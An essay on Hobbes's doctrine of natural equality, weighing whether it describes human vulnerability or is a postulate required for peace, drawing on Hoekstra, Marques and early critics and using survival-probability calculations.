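# Whether Hobbes's natural equality is a fact about human vulnerability or a postulate needed for peace

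## What Hobbes says about equality and why its status is disputed

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) defended absolute government in his best-known book, *Leviathan* (1651). Part of his defence is the claim that human beings are by nature equal. In chapter 13 he argues that they are equal because the weakest person can kill the strongest. In chapter 15 he tells his readers to acknowledge one another as equals even if nature has made them unequal. Scholars disagree about how the two statements fit together. Some take natural equality to be a fact about human bodies and minds, and the basis for the rest of the theory. Others take it to be something people must grant one another to have peace, whatever the facts are.

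Edmundson (2025), in *Hobbes, Toleration, Stability, Government*, counts natural equality as one of three good ideas from which Hobbes derived "distressing conclusions". One such conclusion is that reason requires people to submit to their ruler even in matters of conscience.

### The civil war and the three versions of the theory

Hobbes lived through the breakdown of English government in the 1640s, when king and Parliament went to war. The historian Noel Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, places him firmly on the royalist side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Hobbes concluded that the burdens of even the most oppressive government are slight beside the miseries of civil war, and that any government short of an absolute one tends to collapse into civil war. He therefore thought people do best to submit to an absolute authority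 and stay obedient.

Royalists disliked Hobbes's argument because it derived the king's authority from the consent of his subjects, not from divine right or biblical precedent, and most of his contemporaries associated consent with arguments for revolt. Hobbes also started from individuals. As Malcolm points out, no community exists at the start to consent for everyone, so each person must consent for himself, and each person's consent counts as much as anyone else's. The theory therefore includes some form of equality before Hobbes offers any argument about strength or wit.

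Hobbes set out the theory in three works. He finished *The Elements of Law* in 1640, but it was not printed until 1650. *De Cive* ("On the Citizen") appeared in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651, the same year as *Leviathan*. He published a revised Latin *Leviathan* in 1668.

Natural equality appears in every version, but the wording changes. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes began from the claims that grown men differ little in strength and knowledge and that a weaker man can easily destroy a stronger one. He concluded that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", which sounds partly like a finding and partly like advice. In *De Cive*, he came close to a definition: "They are equals, who can do equal things one against the other." He reasoned that killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, so those who can kill can do equal things.

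### From the state of nature to the sovereign

The state of nature is the condition of people with no common power over them. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes instead calls it "the natural condition of mankind". Kinch Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, warns against picturing it as a stage in early history. People are in it whenever they lack a commonwealth (Hobbes's word for a state), whether they have not yet set one up or theirs has fallen apart. Hobbes's examples are the native peoples of America, as he imagined them, countries in civil war, and sovereigns, who watch one another across their frontiers with weapons ready.

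This condition is a war of every man against every man. By war Hobbes means any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and there is no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Nobody farms, builds or trades when he cannot count on keeping what he makes, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Equality helps cause this war because people of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing therefore become enemies, and mutual distrust makes it reasonable to strike first.

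In this condition each person has the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever he judges will preserve him. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes derives this right from the claim that it is not against reason for a man to protect his own life. A right to the end brings a right to the means. Each man must also be the judge of which means he needs, because if a neighbour could judge his danger for him, he could by the same reasoning judge the neighbour's verdict. Since almost anything might help someone stay alive, everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. Such a right is worth very little, because someone as strong or stronger has it too. It is only a liberty, so nobody else has a duty to stand aside.

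Hobbes's laws of nature are rules, found by reason, for how people can preserve themselves, chiefly by securing peace. The first is to seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to everything, provided others will do the same, and to be content with as much liberty against others as one would allow them. The third is to keep one's covenants. *Leviathan* lists nineteen laws, and the ninth concerns equality.

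Hobbes writes that people "improperly" call the laws of nature laws, since they are conclusions about what helps people preserve themselves and become laws in the strict sense only as commands of God. They always bind the conscience, but they bind conduct only where it is safe to follow them, since a man who kept them while nobody else did would make himself prey to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators still disagree on whether these laws are rules of prudence, divine commands or moral imperatives of some other sort, so the ninth law's authority is uncertain too.

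A covenant is a contract in which at least one party is to perform later and the other has to trust him. In the state of nature, a covenant that rests on mutual trust is void as soon as either side has a reasonable suspicion, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without the fear of some power that can punish. Hobbes adds that no one can suppose such a power in a condition "where all men are equall" and each man judges whether his own fears are justified. Equality therefore not only helps to start the war but also explains why nobody can enforce an agreement to end it.

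So people must create such a power, and Hobbes describes two ways they can do it. In the first, each person covenants with every other to obey the same person or assembly, which becomes the sovereign. In the second, people promise to obey a conqueror in return for their lives. Hobbes regards the two as equally legitimate, since fear is the motive in both. The sovereign may be one person, a few or the whole people, but its authority must be undivided and unlimited. Subjects keep the right to defend their own lives, and their obligation ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them.

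Hobbes was probably not describing events he thought had happened. Malcolm reads the covenant as a way to show what the members of any political community have already committed themselves to. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes wrote for people who already had a government, and described the state of nature so bleakly to frighten them into keeping that government.

### The two passages

Hobbes opens chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that nature has made people equal in body and mind. He grants that one man is sometimes plainly stronger or quicker than another, but argues that "when all is reckoned together" the difference is too small for anyone to claim a benefit that another may not claim as well. Physically, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

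Hobbes finds "a greater equality amongst men, than that of strength" in the faculties of the mind. He sets aside science, which few people have and nobody is born with. That leaves prudence, which he says is only experience, and equal time gives equal experience to all who apply themselves equally. He suggests that readers who find this incredible are vain about their own wisdom. Nearly everyone is satisfied with his share of wisdom, he argues, and there is ordinarily no better sign of equal distribution.

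The other passage comes two chapters later, where Hobbes introduces the ninth law of nature. He begins as if chapter 13 had settled the matter. The question of who is the better man has no place in the state of nature, he says, because all are equal there, and the inequality now in the world comes from civil laws. He then rejects Aristotle's view that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes replies that very few people are foolish enough to prefer being governed by others to governing themselves, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who distrust their own wisdom.

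In the next sentence, Hobbes considers both possibilities. If nature has made men equal, "that equalitie is to be acknowledged". If it has made them unequal, people who think themselves equal will still make peace only on equal terms, so "such equalitie must be admitted". Both cases lead to the same law, "That every man acknowledge other for his Equall by Nature". Hobbes calls the breach of this law pride. A tenth law depends on it: no one entering into peace may keep for himself any right he would not be content for everyone else to keep.

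The passages are hard to reconcile. Chapter 13 opens by describing people as equal and giving evidence for it, while the ninth law demands that people acknowledge equality. Hobbes derives the law twice, first supposing that the description is true and then supposing that it is false. If the law holds either way, it is not obvious what purpose the description serves. The two kinds of equality also seem to have opposite effects. The marginal headings of chapter 13 go from equality to "diffidence" (distrust) and from diffidence to war, so equality looks like the problem that government exists to solve. In chapter 15, however, peace is impossible without equality.

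Hobbes had already argued for the second branch in *The Elements of Law*, eleven years before *Leviathan*. There he wrote that even if people did differ by nature as Aristotle thought, they would never agree on who the superior ones were, and that "for peace sake" each must acknowledge the other as his equal. He also revised *Leviathan* later. Hoekstra, in "Hobbesian Equality", his chapter in Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013), notes that two flat statements that all men are equal, one in chapter 14 and one in chapter 15, are missing from the Latin version. The revised passage in chapter 15 makes clear that Hobbes's target is the doctrine of a natural hierarchy.

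### The two readings

On the factual reading, Hobbes's argument rests on a true description of human powers or vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists equality among his empirical assumptions: people are similar enough in mind and body that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the rest. Similarly, according to *Equality and Unsociability* (2023), Hobbes ascribes roughly equal powers to all adult men and women in the state of nature.

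On the postulate reading, people should grant equality for the sake of peace, and Hobbes's argument does not require them to actually be equal. Hoekstra, the main proponent of this reading, argues in Lloyd's collection that Hobbes's case depends on people's unwillingness to put up with unequal treatment in peace. On this view, people must acknowledge one another as equals because they will otherwise be inclined to destroy one another.

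Both sides accept that Hobbes asserts natural equality in chapter 13, and Hoekstra reports the assertion when summarising that chapter. They disagree about how much of the argument depends on it. *Hobbes on Equality*, a paper that sets Hobbes against the royalist writers of his day, takes a position between the two, presenting him as both believing in natural equality and using it as an instrument.

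Part of the difficulty is that "equal" may mean four different things here:

- Equality of faculties: people have roughly equal strength, prudence and other natural abilities.
- Mutual vulnerability: any person can kill any other, whether or not the chances are equal.
- Equality of right: no one is by nature subject to another, so all have the same natural liberty.
- Acknowledged equality: people grant one another equal standing, whatever their abilities.

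Hobbes shifts between these senses of equality without saying so, and so do his readers. The encyclopedia's sentence about similar minds and bodies, for instance, treats the first two as one, though people could differ enormously in strength and still all be able to kill one another. Hobbes's ninth law of nature requires only the last, that people acknowledge one another as equals.

The answer matters beyond the study of Hobbes because a factual premise can become false. If his case for government requires people to be roughly equal in power, or at least vulnerable to one another's violence, it could fail if the means of power changed. Artificial intelligence might bring such a change if it gave some party an advantage that no plot or alliance of the weak could overcome. A postulate of equality might survive, since people could still refuse peace on unequal terms, but a party that powerful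 might not need their agreement.

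## Whether people are equal in strength and prudence

The factual reading would be easiest to defend if people's faculties were in fact equal. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes adds two arguments for this equality that do not appear in earlier versions of his theory. One is that the differences between people are small when everything is reckoned together, and the other appeals to everyone's satisfaction with his own wisdom. Hoekstra suggests that Hobbes had come to think his earlier case needed strengthening.

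### "When all is reckoned together"

The opening sentence of the chapter contains a short argument:

1. One person is sometimes plainly stronger in body or quicker in mind than another.
2. When everything about them is counted, the difference between any two people is small.
3. So neither can claim a benefit that the other may not claim as well.

Hobbes's argument for equality depends on the claim that the differences between people are small overall, but he does not explain how to add them up. On physical strength, he says only that the weakest can kill the strongest, which shows that the strong are vulnerable but does not show that the weak are nearly as strong.

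Readers have often supposed that Hobbes meant advantages and drawbacks to cancel out. The satirist John Eachard made fun of this idea in his 1672 dialogue *Mr. Hobbs's state of nature considered*, in which a sceptical young man called Timothy argues with a pompous philosopher called Philautus. In *Le philosophe en philaute*, Corréard identifies Philautus as a caricature of Hobbes. Timothy imagines four grown men falling in a shower of rain onto an empty island. He says they had better not fight for it, since Philautus teaches that men are equal by nature: Roger may have huge legs, but Dick may have the quicker eye, and if Tumbler has a very large fist, Towser may have better breath and longer nails.

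The joke contains a good objection. Long nails may not be worth as much in a fight as a large fist, and there is no reason to expect a man with a large fist to have short nails. Hoekstra points out that, without some further assumption, someone who is superior in one respect is just as likely to be superior as inferior in another. James Tyrrell made much the same complaint in 1692, observing that the stronger man may be as cunning as the weaker. If one person can have several advantages and another several disadvantages, taking all their qualities into account may widen the gap between them.

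In the "Review, and Conclusion" at the end of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that one person can have very different excellences. Hoekstra identifies his unnamed target as Juan Huarte, the author of a famous book on the varieties of human wit, who had suggested that some mental capacities are contrary and cannot be combined. If Huarte had been right, people who excelled in one of these capacities would have lacked another, which would have provided some of the balance between people that the argument in chapter 13 seems to need.

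On a more modest reading, Hobbes's conclusion is about what a person can claim, and he may mean only that nobody is superior enough to make others accept his claim as settling the matter. Marques (2009), in *Hobbes e a medida da desigualdade entre os homens* ("Hobbes and the Measure of the Inequality among Men"), reads the sentence in roughly this way. He takes the equality to be relative to a purpose, in that nobody can impose his will on everyone else by natural strength or sharpness. I find this the better reading, but it gives up equality of faculties, because people could differ enormously in ability and still all lack that kind of power.

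### Prudence and equal time

Hobbes defines prudence as skill in guessing from past experience what will happen or what will serve one's purpose. He holds that prudence comes only from experience and that equal time gives people equal experience, so he infers that they are nearly equal in prudence.

The conclusion follows only if people have in fact had equal time and applied themselves equally. Hobbes does not assert this, and it is plainly false of a man of sixty and a boy of fifteen. He could limit the claim to people of the same age, habits and education, but then, as Hoekstra observes, it comes close to the truism that people who are much alike are much alike.

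Even the limited claim conflicts with what Hobbes wrote elsewhere. In part 1, chapter 4 of *The Elements of Law*, he says that people with quick imaginations are, other things being equal, more prudent than people with slow ones, because "they observe more in less time". Two people of the same age who apply themselves equally will therefore not gain equal experience if one has a quicker imagination.

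Marques proposes a way to reconcile chapter 8, where Hobbes describes large differences of wit, with chapter 13, where he denies them. On this account, chapter 8 is about civil society, where people want different things, and want them with different intensity, so they attend to different things and learn at different rates. Chapter 13 is about the state of nature, where everyone lives in fear of violent death. Nobody there can risk being careless, and everybody must attend to the same few matters, such as food, shelter and defence against attack. Fear therefore makes people's passions alike, and each person's prudence develops as far as it can.

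This ingenious suggestion explains why Hobbes might have expected *less* inequality of prudence in the state of nature, but it does not show that people there would be equally prudent. Even if each person's prudence develops as far as it can, people with quicker imaginations will still get further. Hobbes also does not say that fear makes everyone's passions alike. In chapter 13 he distinguishes people who enjoy conquest for its own sake from people who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds". And if the state of nature includes the aftermath of a fallen government, some people will enter it with twenty years' experience as soldiers and others with twenty years' experience as clerks.

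Hobbes also protects the claim by excluding the abilities in which people most obviously differ. He sets aside science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, and all "the arts grounded upon words", which include eloquence. People pick up prudence while attending to other things, he explains, but not science. A few lines later he allows that people will readily admit that others are wittier, more eloquent or more learned than themselves.

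Marques defends the exemption by arguing that science needs settled institutions and would be of little use to people struggling to stay alive. Hobbes does list arts and letters among the things missing from the state of nature. But Hoekstra replies that people who have already made progress in science may fall into that state when their government collapses, and that Hobbes would presumably have counted himself among them if he had not fled the civil war.

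I think Hobbes's omission of eloquence is the more serious difficulty. He relies on plots and alliances to make the weak a match for the strong. Marques notes that both depend on the mind, since plotters need foresight and people forming an alliance have to persuade and coordinate others. People who speak well will usually be better at gathering allies. Hobbes's comparison of minds therefore leaves out an ability that matters a great deal to his argument about physical strength.

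### Everyone's contentment with his own wisdom

Hobbes's appeal to contentment has four steps:

1. Nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than nearly everyone else.
2. So everyone is content with his share of wisdom.
3. There is ordinarily no better sign that something has been shared out equally than that everyone is content with his share.
4. So people are equal in wisdom.

The passage may be only a joke. Hoekstra compares it with the opening lines of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*, and remarks that readers who laugh at other people's conceit have usually just shown the same conceit themselves. Marques calls the passage a rhetorical flourish that adds nothing of substance. Still, Hobbes kept it in the Latin *Leviathan*, and it is worth assessing as an argument.

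People's contentment with their own wisdom is poor evidence that they are equally wise. When people divide a cake and nobody complains, we have some reason to think the slices are equal, because each person can see the others' slices. But Hobbes says that people see their own wit "at hand" and other men's "at a distance", so they are poorly placed to compare. Their contentment is then evidence of vanity. They would be just as content if wisdom were shared very unequally, provided that foolish people did not notice their foolishness. The observation even counts slightly against equality of judgment, because if everyone ranks himself among the wisest few, most people must be wrong about themselves and a few may be right.

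Vanity does not guarantee contentment either. As Hoekstra says, many people consider themselves unusually attractive without being happy with their looks, and their opinion does not make them all equally attractive.

Hobbes's observation also matters because people who think themselves wiser than their neighbours will not want to take orders from them. This belief in *inequality* would cause trouble whether or not it was true.

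### Hobbes on natural inequality

In *The Elements of Law*, part 1, chapter 14, Hobbes introduces the state of nature by listing the natural powers that make up human nature: strength of body, experience, reason and passion. Hoekstra has searched Hobbes's works for his views on each power, and finds that Hobbes treats people as naturally unequal in all four.

Hobbes writes in chapter 10 of the same part that people "differ much in constitution of body", and that this gives them different appetites and different wits. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he defines natural power as the *eminence* of a faculty of body or mind, such as extraordinary strength or prudence, so a faculty that everyone had in equal measure would not count as a natural power. He also says in chapter 14 that there can be "inequality of Power" in the state of nature, although people often discover it only by fighting. This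 passage is especially hard to reconcile with the factual reading, because Hobbes cannot be attributing the inequality to civil laws.

Hobbes thought experience varies mainly with age. He says in both *The Elements of Law* (part 1, chapter 4) and *De Cive* (chapter 9) that older people are generally more prudent than younger ones. His friend John Aubrey reported that Hobbes would rather take medical advice from an old woman who had sat at many sickbeds than from the most learned physician without experience. But Hobbes did not think prudence gave anyone a title to rule. In chapter 8 of *Leviathan*, he says that a plain farmer is more prudent about his own household than a privy counsellor is about another man's.

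Chapter 10 of part 1 of *The Elements of Law* is about how people differ in their powers of discernment, and Hobbes traces some of these differences to the body. In chapter 11 of *De Homine* (1658), he says that foolishness is the fault of nature alone. In chapter 8 of *Leviathan*, on the intellectual virtues, he says that a virtue is something people value because some have more of it than others: "if all things were equally in all men, nothing would be prized".

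Marques points out that the chapter also contains some evidence on the other side. Hobbes says there that people acquire "natural" wit through use and experience, without formal teaching, rather than having it from birth. He argues that if differences of wit came from the brain, people would differ as much in sight and hearing as they do in judgment, and they do not. He traces the differences to the passions, especially to how much a person desires power, riches, knowledge or honour. So a good deal of the inequality he describes may be acquired. But he adds that the passions differ partly because of education and partly because of bodily constitution, so some of the inequality is still natural.

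Hobbes thought differences of passion mattered a great deal in the state of nature. In *The Elements of Law*, part 1, chapter 14, he derives general distrust from them. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he finds a "diversity of Nature" in people's aptness for society and says some are too stubborn to live in it. Not every such difference is an inequality, since timidity is not simply a lesser degree of boldness. Hoekstra answers that courage, hope and curiosity affect who wins and who survives, and in that sense make people unequal in power.

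Somebody who believes in *rough* equality can accept that people differ, and Hobbes rarely says in these passages by how much and never gives a measure. But he does not treat the differences as trivial. He says they decide battles, make older people better judges than younger ones, and leave some people unfit for society.

### Peleau's objection

François Peleau, one of Hobbes's younger French correspondents, saw the difficulty and wrote to Hobbes in August 1656. Electronic Enlightenment's *Letter listing for 1650–1659* includes a separate paper of objections to *De Cive* with the letter. According to Hoekstra, who considers him the cleverest of Hobbes's critical correspondents, Peleau argued that people could be equal in the state of nature only if they were equal in the faculties that make up human nature, and that they are not equal in strength, experience, reason or passion. Hobbes lists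 the same four faculties, and Peleau could have supported his point about each of them from Hobbes's own books.

He also objected to *De Cive*'s argument that people are equal because they can kill one another. Some people are ill, insane, foolish, small or extremely timid, and he thought these cases refuted the argument.

Hobbes answered, but his letter is lost, and we know of it only from what François du Verdus and Peleau wrote to him in October. Du Verdus described it as a *response galante*, a gracious reply, that dealt carefully with each of Peleau's points. Peleau began by disavowing his errors, then corrected himself and said that Hobbes had cleared up all his doubts. He thanked Hobbes for his frankness and said he must now call him his master, because Hobbes had given him a lesson not shared with the public.

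We do not know how Hobbes answered the objection. Peleau's words about frankness and the public could mean that Hobbes admitted something in private that he would not put in print. They could equally be the politeness of a young man pleased to have a long letter from a famous philosopher, and any private letter contains a lesson the public does not share.

### Whether equality of mind matters more than equality of body

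*A "Levelling fancy"*, a thesis on civic equality in Hobbes, argues that mental equality bears more directly on the social contract than bodily equality does, and that it is a mistake to concentrate on bodies, as discussions of Hobbes on equality usually do. It also argues that Hobbes relies on mental equality most in his laws of nature. It counts six of the nineteen laws in *Leviathan* as concerned with acknowledging equality, and gives most weight to the eleventh, equity, which requires judges to take natural equality as their benchmark.

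Much can be said for this view. In chapter 13, Hobbes spends one sentence on bodily strength and a whole paragraph on the mind. In chapter 15, he disputes Aristotle's claim that wiser people are born to rule. Plotting, forming alliances and making covenants also all take wits.

But a covenant requires each party to understand what he is promising and why peace is better than war, which people can do without having equal wits. Someone who barely manages it can make a covenant with a genius. The attack on Aristotle does not depend on equal wits either, since Hobbes's main reply is that hardly anyone is foolish enough to prefer being governed by others. And a judge can treat a clever man and a dull one impartially without believing them equally clever.

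I think the thesis is right that Hobbes cares more about claims to superior wisdom than about claims to superior strength. But his theory would be poorly supported if it depended on people actually being equal in mind, because his arguments for mental equality are the weakest he gives.

### Why Hobbes asserts equality at all

Hobbes almost certainly noticed the problem. He discusses the differences between people's wits in chapter 8 of *Leviathan*, only five chapters before he declares people equal.

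Perhaps Hobbes simply believed that people are naturally equal, as Eleanor Curran argues in *Hobbes on Equality*. That would explain why he asserts it, but not the many passages that suggest otherwise. Those passages would be less of a problem if he believed mainly in an equality of rank and never thought that people were equally able.

Marques thinks that Hobbes agreed with Aristotle about unequal minds and had a political reason to play the inequality down. In the state of nature, nobody can plan far ahead, so greater foresight is worth little. Under a stable government, a small advantage in foresight can grow into a large advantage in wealth and power. Everyone is still better off than without government, but the successful may forget how much they owe to it, and the less successful will resent being told they are inferior. Marques even suggests that Hobbes misdescribed Aristotle on purpose,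 as a hint to careful readers. That seems to me to go too far, because Hobbes was often unfair to Aristotle and may just have been unfair again.

Hoekstra thinks that Hobbes wanted people to acknowledge equality whatever their abilities. He suggests that, because Hobbes was a careful writer, the weakness of Hobbes's arguments for equal ability should make us ask whether Hobbes was trying to prove it.

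## Whether anyone can kill anyone

Hobbes had a better argument for natural equality, and it does not require people to be much alike in strength or wit. It starts from how easily human beings die. In *The Elements of Law* (part 1, chapter 14), he remarks that it takes little force to end a man's life. Two years later Hobbes, in *De Cive*, turned the observation into a short proof:

1. Even the weakest grown person can easily kill the strongest.
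2. Killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another.
3. So any two grown people can do the greatest thing to each other, and in that respect they can do equal things.
4. People who can do equal things to each other are equals.
5. So all grown people are by nature equal.

Hobbes's proof depends on "how brittle the frame of our humane body is". He says that when the body dies, its strength, vigour and wisdom die with it, so a strong man's other advantages cannot make up for his being vulnerable to a weak man who could kill him. He also calls death the chief of natural evils and says that people avoid it as naturally as a stone falls.

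*The Elements of Law* adds that people start fights with no assurance that they have the advantage, and often find out who is stronger only by fighting. Someone who is in fact stronger may therefore be unable to count on it beforehand.

In *De Cive*, each man relies on his own strength. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains that the weakest could kill the strongest "by secret machination or by confederacy with others that are in the same danger". A secret plot, such as poisoning or a stabbing at night, can succeed because everyone has to eat and sleep, and a sleeping man cannot use his strength. In a confederacy, several weak people overpower one strong one.

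### The step from "can kill" to "equal"

The proof moves from a capacity that everyone has to a capacity that everyone has equally. Two archers may both be able to hit a target, although one hits it nine times in ten and the other once in ten. Similarly, every adult might be able to kill every other, although some would be far more likely to succeed. Hoekstra points out that Hobbes never claims here that people's capacities to kill are equal. If Hobbes derives equality from these capacities, he does so from capacities that may be very unequal.

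James Tyrrell compared Hobbes's weak man to the weaker bird in a cockfight. If gamblers lay five to one against that bird, it has about a one in six chance of winning. It may still win by a lucky stroke, but nobody would say afterwards that the two birds were equal by nature.

Tyrrell also complained that the argument would make people equal to insects, since almost any creature may at some time kill a man by force or surprise. He recalled the story of a pope, identified by Hoekstra as Adrian IV, who choked on a fly in his drink. If the fly had done it on purpose, Tyrrell wrote, Hobbes's reasoning would make the fly and the pope equal by nature.

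Hobbes could answer that a fly cannot plan a death, whereas a person who wants someone dead can choose the time and the weapon. That is a fair reply, but it depends on what "can kill" means. If it means only that the killing might happen, the first step of the proof is true of nearly everyone, but also of flies. If it means that someone who sets out to kill has a reasonable chance of succeeding, the step excludes flies, but the argument then rests on people's chances, which differ.

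The remark about "little force" gives Hobbes some support. If nearly everyone is strong enough to kill, extra strength adds little to a person's power to kill. But strength also helps people defend themselves, because a strong man can knock a knife out of his attacker's hand. Little force is enough only when the victim cannot resist, so the argument works best for ambushes. In an ambush the more watchful person has the advantage, and as Tyrrell said, the stronger man may be just as lucky in surprising the weaker.

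Perhaps Hobbes was only defining equals as people who can each kill the other, whatever the odds. Nobody can refute a definition, but Hobbes uses this one to argue that war in the state of nature cannot end in victory, because the people fighting it are equal. That conclusion does not follow if one side wins nine fights in ten.

The royalist bishop John Bramhall had a different complaint. He said that on Hobbes's account, a son with as strong an arm and as good a cudgel as his father is as good a man as his father. Bramhall assumed that calling two people equal meant saying something about their worth or rank. Hobbes's proof is only about what people can do to each other, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not show that they deserved the same respect.

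Tyrrell did agree that people are naturally equal in their need for food, clothing and liberty, so a man who claims these for himself must allow them to anyone else in the same need. This kind of equality does not depend on how easily people can kill one another, and Tyrrell thought it encouraged friendship rather than war.

### Equality with the help of allies

The argument from alliances attracted ridicule soon after *Leviathan* appeared. In *Observations, censvres & confutations of divers errors*, published in 1657 with a preface signed "William Pike", William Lucy complained that Hobbes's reasoning about confederacy would let a fly compete with a man, because a fly with enough company, he said, can do anything.

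Lucy's joke points to a real weakness. If it takes three people to kill a strong man, they are a match for him only together. Hoekstra concludes that people who must form groups to be equal are not equal as individuals. *Leviathan* also drops *De Cive*'s condition that a man rely on his own strength, since it allows him allies.

Alliances also do not reliably cancel out differences in strength. Tyrrell noted that if a weak man joins someone as strong as his enemy, the two have the advantage, so the argument proves more than equality. The strong man can also find allies as strong and clever as himself, which may widen the gap.

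Hobbes's phrase "in the same danger" suggests a partial answer. The more dangerous a man becomes, the more people have a reason to combine against him, so the strongest person may not be the safest. But in chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a reputation for power is itself a kind of power, because it attracts people who need protection, and that power grows as it goes, like a heavy body picking up speed. Frightened people may therefore join the strong man instead of plotting against him.

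Conspirators also face the difficulty that Hobbes finds in all covenants of mutual trust, since each must rely on the others not to warn the victim or desert at the last moment. The weak may still combine, particularly when the danger is immediate. That possibility shows that a strong man is not safe, but not that he is in as much danger as everyone else.

### Alpha and Gamma

Hoekstra tests the argument from killing with two imaginary people. Alpha has a 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma in a fight, and Gamma has a 4 in 10 chance of killing Alpha. Hoekstra chooses close odds because Hobbes says the differences between people are small.

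Even this difference matters. If Alpha and Gamma have some idea of the odds and both want the same piece of land, Alpha may advance and Gamma retreat. If they have no idea of the odds, they may behave alike, but people like Alpha will still survive more often than people like Gamma.

According to Hoekstra, Hobbes allows for repeated dealings in the state of nature, in which people acquire reputations and others treat them accordingly. This answers a possible objection that people there fight to the death and seldom meet twice, so they never learn one another's strength. Gamma may also have watched Alpha fight someone else.

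Hoekstra then considers a bolder defence, on which death is infinitely bad. Suppose that Alpha now has only a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the fight and Gamma has a 9 in 10 chance, leaving aside fights in which both die or neither does. A common way to weigh a risk is to multiply how bad the outcome is by how likely it is:

- Alpha: 0.1 × (−∞) = −∞
- Gamma: 0.9 × (−∞) = −∞

Both face an infinite expected loss, so the fight is equally unacceptable to them, and in that sense they are equal. This would be true even if Alpha's risk were one in a million, since any risk above zero gives an infinite expected loss.

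This defence proves too much. A king's footman may poison him, or his chambermaid may stab him in his sleep, so his risk is above zero. By this calculation, each of his servants is his equal, although he commands an army. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes would accept the conclusion and say that the king is *naturally* equal to his servants and superior only by human arrangement.

That answer is consistent, but it means this kind of equality cannot explain what is special about the state of nature, because it also exists at court. Hoekstra even suggests that government makes people more equally vulnerable. Subjects are all in little danger from one another and great danger from the sovereign, whose power makes their natural differences unimportant.

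The defence is also wrong about how people choose. Hoekstra observes that many people will cross a busy road to buy sweeter fruit. If death were infinitely bad, no fruit would be worth the risk. Hobbes did not think people valued survival above everything else either. He says that they want comfort as well as survival, that they sometimes fight only for pleasure, and that some prefer death to dishonour.

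Treating every risk of death as infinitely bad is also a problem for Hobbes's case for government. People die by violence under governments too, though less often. If any risk of death is infinitely bad, this smaller risk is no better than the larger one in the state of nature, so nobody has a reason to leave it.

Hobbes could avoid this by supposing that people compare their chances of death first and consider other things only to break a tie. They would then prefer government wherever it made them safer. But they would also prefer Alpha's 1 in 10 risk to Gamma's 9 in 10, so Alpha and Gamma would no longer be equal. Neither this assumption nor the earlier one lets Hobbes keep both their equality and the reason for government.

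### Surviving many fights

A finite loss is enough for Hobbes's argument if the danger keeps returning. In *De Cive*, he says a conqueror in the state of nature faces so much danger that it would be "accounted a Miracle" if even the strongest lived to old age. He gives the peoples of America as examples, without figures.

A simple calculation shows how this could be true. Let *p* be a person's chance of dying in one violent encounter, and suppose that it stays the same each time and that one outcome does not affect the next. His chance of surviving one encounter is 1 − *p*, and his chance of surviving two is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). His chance of surviving *n* encounters is:

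(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, Alpha has a 53 per cent chance of surviving six encounters and a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven. He is therefore more likely than not to be dead by the seventh. Hoekstra says that with one fight a day Alpha will probably die in less than a week, which is very slightly too soon. A smaller risk gives him much longer:

| Risk of death in each encounter | Encounter by which death is likelier than not | Time this takes at one encounter a day | Chance of surviving 30 years at one encounter a month |
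|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7th | 1 week | practically none |
| 1 in 100 | about the 69th | about 10 weeks | about 3 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | about the 693rd | nearly 2 years | about 70 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | about the 6,900th | about 19 years | about 96 per cent |

Gamma, whose risk of dying in a fight is 9 in 10, will probably die in his first. Alpha does much better, but after 22 fights his chance of being alive is down to about 1 in 10, the same as Gamma's after one. If each fights once a day, Alpha reaches those odds three weeks later than Gamma.

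The table also shows that the number of fights matters as much as the risk in each. A person who runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed every day will probably die within two years, while someone who runs it once a month will probably survive for thirty years. Hobbes says that war includes long periods without fighting, so his argument needs an assumption about how often violence breaks out.

The assumption that the risk stays the same is especially doubtful for strong people. Hoekstra objects that someone with superior power who is determined to exploit it may become steadily less vulnerable. Suppose that every victory brings Alpha more followers and halves his risk, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, then 1 in 40, and so on. His chance of surviving never falls below about 81 per cent, however many fights he has, so he could reach old age without a miracle.

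To avoid this result, Hobbes has to assume that a conqueror's risk does not keep falling. It might not, because he may make new enemies as quickly as he gains followers, and his followers may be dangerous too, since he eats and sleeps among them. If they are obedient, he has in effect founded a commonwealth by conquest. He and his followers are then no longer in the state of nature with one another, although he may still be in it with his neighbours.

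### Common and equal vulnerability

Alpha and Gamma are both in serious danger, but not equal danger. Vulnerability is *common* if everyone runs a serious risk of dying at other people's hands, and *equal* only if everyone runs the same risk. Hobbes's proof establishes at most that vulnerability is common, but he writes as if he had established that it is equal.

According to Hoekstra, Hobbes's case for government needs only common vulnerability. Each person can foresee that he will not survive a long series of violent encounters, so each has reason to prefer living under a government, if he can get one. Two people can agree that government is better than war even if one is more likely to win a fight.

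But Alpha's reason for agreeing weakens as his risk of being killed falls. Suppose that under government he has a 99 per cent chance of escaping violent death for the next thirty years, and that without it he would face one dangerous encounter a month. Suppose also that he gives death a value of zero, rather than treating it as infinitely bad, and cares only about the value of the thirty years and his chance of surviving them. How much better would life in the state of nature have to be before he preferred it?

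- If his risk in each encounter is 1 in 100, life there would have to be about 37 times as good.
- If it is 1 in 1,000, life there would have to be about 1.4 times as good.
- If it is 1 in 10,000, life there would have to be only about 3 per cent better.

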